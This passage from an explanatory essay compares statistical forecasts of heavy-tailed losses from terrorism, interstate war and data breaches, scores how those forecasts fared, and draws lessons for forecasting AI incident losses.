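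|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 13.5 | 9 | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 20 | 21.2 | 14 | 8.6% | 2.9% |

Multiplying the probabilities for the two years shows that the trend model assigned the recorded counts about ten times the probability that the baseline did, so its total logarithmic score is better by 2.3.

That makes the trend model look better than it should, partly because an invented catalogue is unusually smooth, and partly because the analyst might well not have chosen a trend at the end of year 3. The counts up to then were 4, 6 and 9, which are compatible with a constant rate (p = 0.17). The backtest also hardly tests the severity curve. The model implies an average of only 0.33 losses above $1 billion over years 4 and 5 combined, so the chance of seeing none was 72%.

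### Terrorism

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) investigated whether an attack as large as that of 11 September 2001 was a fluke. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. The 11 September attacks killed 2,749 people in New York City alone, nearly six times as many as the next-largest attack in the database.

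They removed the attack from the data, resampled the remaining attacks thousands of times, and each time fitted a curve to those that killed at least ten people. They then calculated the chance that a record of this length would include an attack as large as the one they had removed. A power law with a tail shape ξ of about 0.7 gave 30%. Two curves whose tails eventually fall faster, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, gave 19% and 11%. When they also let the ten-death threshold vary, the power law's figure rose to 35%, with a 90% interval of 18% to 67%. The data couldn't show which curve was right, but the attack didn't look like an outlier under any of them.

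Clauset and Woodard also tested the method on simulated data for which they knew the true probability. With 100 or more events, its estimates were only a few percent off on average. This is a useful check of the calculation, but the simulated data followed a power law, so the test doesn't show that real attacks do.

To forecast 2012 to 2021, they had to assume how many deadly attacks would happen. The yearly number had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan. They used three scenarios:

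| Curve | 400 attacks a year | 2,000 attacks a year | 10,000 attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 4% | 19% | 64% |

These are the chances of at least one attack as large as the one in New York. They depend more on the assumed number of attacks than on the curve, even though most of the statistical work went into the curve.

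No attack between 2012 and 2021 was that large, at least as databases usually count them. Islamic State's massacre of captured cadets at Camp Speicher in Iraq in June 2014 killed more than 1,000 people. That August, the group killed thousands of Yazidis around Sinjar, over many days and in many places. An analyst who counted those killings as one attack could conclude that an attack that large did occur.

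If the usual count of 2,000 attacks a year is right, the chance of no such attack was 54% under the power law and 81% under the log-normal, so seeing none favours the log-normal by a factor of only 1.5. With 10,000 attacks a year, the chance of none was just 6% under the power law, so seeing none would be much stronger evidence against it. Anyone scoring the forecast therefore has to use the number of attacks that actually happened.

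*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) criticized the method for predicting rare events from large-scale historical trends alone. In *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, Clauset and Woodard (2014) pointed to the smooth worldwide distribution of attack sizes, which they took as a sign that the frequency of much smaller attacks can give accurate estimates for large ones. That inference is reasonable, but one decade without a very large attack can't confirm it.

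### War

States have fought relatively few large wars with each other since 1945, a pattern historians call the long peace. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, examined whether it reflects a real change or a run of luck. The data cover 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003. According to *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the smallest had 1,000 battle deaths (the minimum for inclusion) and the largest, the Second World War, 16.6 million. A new war began every 1.91 years on average.

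Clauset found that the whole record of wars is consistent with a stationary process. The long peace would have to last nearly 100 more years before the record alone could show otherwise. He told Nautilus it could take 100 to 140 years, but that a model with information on who fights, where and why might shorten the wait.

A rough calculation shows why a change in the rate of large wars takes so long to detect. If "large" means the largest quarter of wars, one begins every 7.6 years on average. Suppose that rate halved in 1945. The old rate implies 20 large wars in the 153 years after that, and a count of 12 or fewer would be enough to reject it. At half the rate, there is a 79% chance of a count that low. So even if the rate did halve, we would probably have to wait until about 2100 to be confident of it.

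Failing to reject a constant rate is therefore weak evidence that the rate is constant. But Clauset's result limits how large any change can have been, since a large enough fall would already be visible in the data.

Taleb and Cirillo go further in a chapter of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), concluding that the risk of violent conflict has not been decreasing and that people who judge it by yearly changes in the average underestimate it. They use conflicts from the past two thousand years, mainly those with more than 50,000 deaths, and adjust for errors in historical casualty estimates. They split conflicts longer than 25 years into shorter ones. They find that a long gap since the last very deadly conflict doesn't make the next one more or less likely.

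The warning about averages is sound for any heavy-tailed record. But the finding of no decline has the same weakness as Clauset's. Tests on a small number of very deadly conflicts would probably miss a moderate decline that began in 1945.

Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) makes the best-known case for a real decline in war. It relies heavily on deaths relative to population and on causes such as trade, democracy and international institutions. Deaths relative to population can fall even if wars remain as frequent and as deadly as before. The world has more than three times as many people as in 1950, so if the number of battle deaths per year had stayed the same, the average person's risk would have fallen by more than two-thirds.

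War sizes alone don't settle whether the share of very large wars fell after 1945. Roughly 10% of wars between 1816 and 1945 had at least 800,000 battle deaths, and perhaps 5% of those from 1946 to 2007 did. But if the true share were still 10%, a sample of 40 wars would include two or fewer that large about 22% of the time.

The argument for a decline therefore depends mostly on what might have caused one. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* warns that some processes that prevent war in the short run could make it more likely later, through feedback or backlash. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led to a war with well over 100,000 battle deaths, but this is only weak evidence against a decline, because in the rough calculation above, one large war in eight years is only 1.2 times as probable at the old rate as at half of it.

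### Data breaches

Data breaches are a closer comparison for AI incidents because the technology, the attackers and the amount of stored data all changed while the record accumulated. Two teams that studied breaches up to 2015 disagreed about whether the breaches were getting worse.

In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) analysed 2,253 US data breaches of almost any size from 2005 to September 2015. They separated malicious breaches, such as hacks, from negligent ones, such as lost laptops. For each group, they fitted models with and without trends and chose between them using a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The best models had no trend in size or frequency. They argued that heavy tails explain the alarming yearly jumps reported in the news. In their simulations, the total number of stolen or exposed records rose by at least 282% from one year to the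 next 17.6% of the time, even though the underlying risk stayed the same.

Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, studied 619 breaches worldwide, each of more than 50,000 records, from 2007 to April 2015. They also found a stable frequency of about 76 a year, but estimated that the tail was getting heavier, with ξ rising from about 1.8 to 2.7. They found a maximum breach size of about 200 million records and expected it to grow by 50% in five years.

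### Why the two teams disagreed

The difference in statistical criteria explains little. Under Edwards and colleagues' criterion, a trend has to raise the log-likelihood by half the log of the number of observations, which is 3.2 for 619 breaches. Letting the tail get heavier raised it by 3.7 in Wheatley and colleagues' data, so their trend would have narrowly passed this test too.

A more important difference is that Edwards and colleagues let the typical breach size vary over time but kept the spread constant. The typical breach in their data was small, with a median of 383 records for negligent breaches and 3,141 for malicious ones. If the largest breaches grow and the small ones stay the same, the typical size hardly changes. They repeated the analysis for breaches of at least 500,000 records and still found no trend, but they had only 93 malicious and 121 negligent breaches of that size.

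Both teams also combined kinds of breach that were changing in different ways. In *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019) analysed 1,713 US breaches of more than 10,000 records, up to September 2017. The total frequency of breaches above 50,000 records was still flat, but hacks had become more frequent, by about 8% a year for those above 10,000 records and 19% a year for those above a million. Hacks also became larger over time, while other kinds of breach stayed roughly the same size.

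### What happened to the breach forecasts

Edwards and colleagues gave a 16.2% chance of at least one malicious breach of 130 million records or more between September 2015 and September 2018. At least three became public in that time: two at Yahoo, of about 500 million and 3 billion accounts, and one at the credit agency Equifax, of about 147 million people. If breaches are independent, their forecast implies about a 1 in 1,200 chance of three or more. If Yahoo's two breaches count as one event, the implied chance of two or more is 1.4%, still low enough to reject the forecast. Their fitted curve also implies less than a 1% chance of a breach of 3 billion records in those three years.

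They had run a backtest before publishing, but it gave little warning. They fitted the model to data up to September 2014 and simulated the following year 50,000 times. The actual total of breached records stayed within the 95% interval, but only 1.08% of the simulations included two breaches as large as those that year at the insurer Anthem and the dating site Ashley Madison. The interval was so wide that the total could fall inside it even if the model got the largest breaches wrong.

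Wheatley and colleagues were right about the direction but forecast far too little growth. Their models with a worsening tail forecast that the worldwide total of breached records since 2007 would reach 4.2 to 5.5 billion by the end of 2019, up from 1.8 billion at the end of 2014. By May 2019, one US database listed 11.6 billion. The databases aren't identical, but removing Yahoo's two breaches still leaves about 8 billion for the US alone.

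The main error was in the estimated maximum size of a breach. Statistical tests strongly supported a limit of around 200 million records, yet the larger Yahoo breach was 15 times that size. Hackers had already taken the data in 2013, but Yahoo didn't disclose the breach until December 2016 or give the full figure until October 2017. Both teams had fitted their models to a record missing its largest event. Wheatley and colleagues did warn that their method couldn't rule out a separate class of much larger breaches, and gave Facebook's 1.4 billion users as an example of how many people were at risk.

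The 2019 paper includes another forecast, made before the outcome was known, of how many records hackers would steal in the US in the second half of 2018. The median was 0.5 billion, with about a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. The paper's abstract puts the outcome near the median, but its main text gives 4.5 billion, nine times the median. Nobody can score the forecast until this discrepancy is resolved, and late reports could also have changed the total.

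### What carries over to AI incidents

The most directly useful lesson comes from Yahoo's delay in disclosure. If a company hid an AI failure for three years, the missing entry would distort both the fitted model and any backtest that ended before the disclosure. Analysts should keep a dated copy of the record used for each forecast and rescore the forecast as late entries arrive. They should also distrust any maximum loss estimated from the losses seen so far, even if the data seem to support it strongly.

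The breach studies also support fitting each kind of incident separately when there are enough incidents of that kind, because the total can stay flat while the most severe kind grows. The terrorism forecast gives a reason to publish results for several assumed rates. An analyst can later use the rate that occurred and test the severity curve separately.

Other findings are harder to apply to AI incidents. Clauset and Woodard had 40 years of data on attacks, and the power-law pattern persisted through large changes in weapons and international politics. The example catalogue has 53 losses over five years, and no comparable evidence shows that the tail of AI losses is stable. Breach researchers also had a simple measure of size, the number of records, and state laws required companies to disclose breaches. Most AI incidents have no measured severity and don't have to be publicly reported.

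AI use is also changing much faster. The fastest growth in the 2019 breach study was 19% a year, whereas Trout and colleagues' index of frontier AI use grew 4.5-fold a year. Fast growth makes some forecasts easier to refute. For example, five years without a billion-dollar loss would be enough to refute the catalogue's trend. But by year 10, businesses will probably be using very different systems, so a forecast that did well over those five years would be better evidence that the forecaster's method works than that the same severity curve will still hold in year 11.
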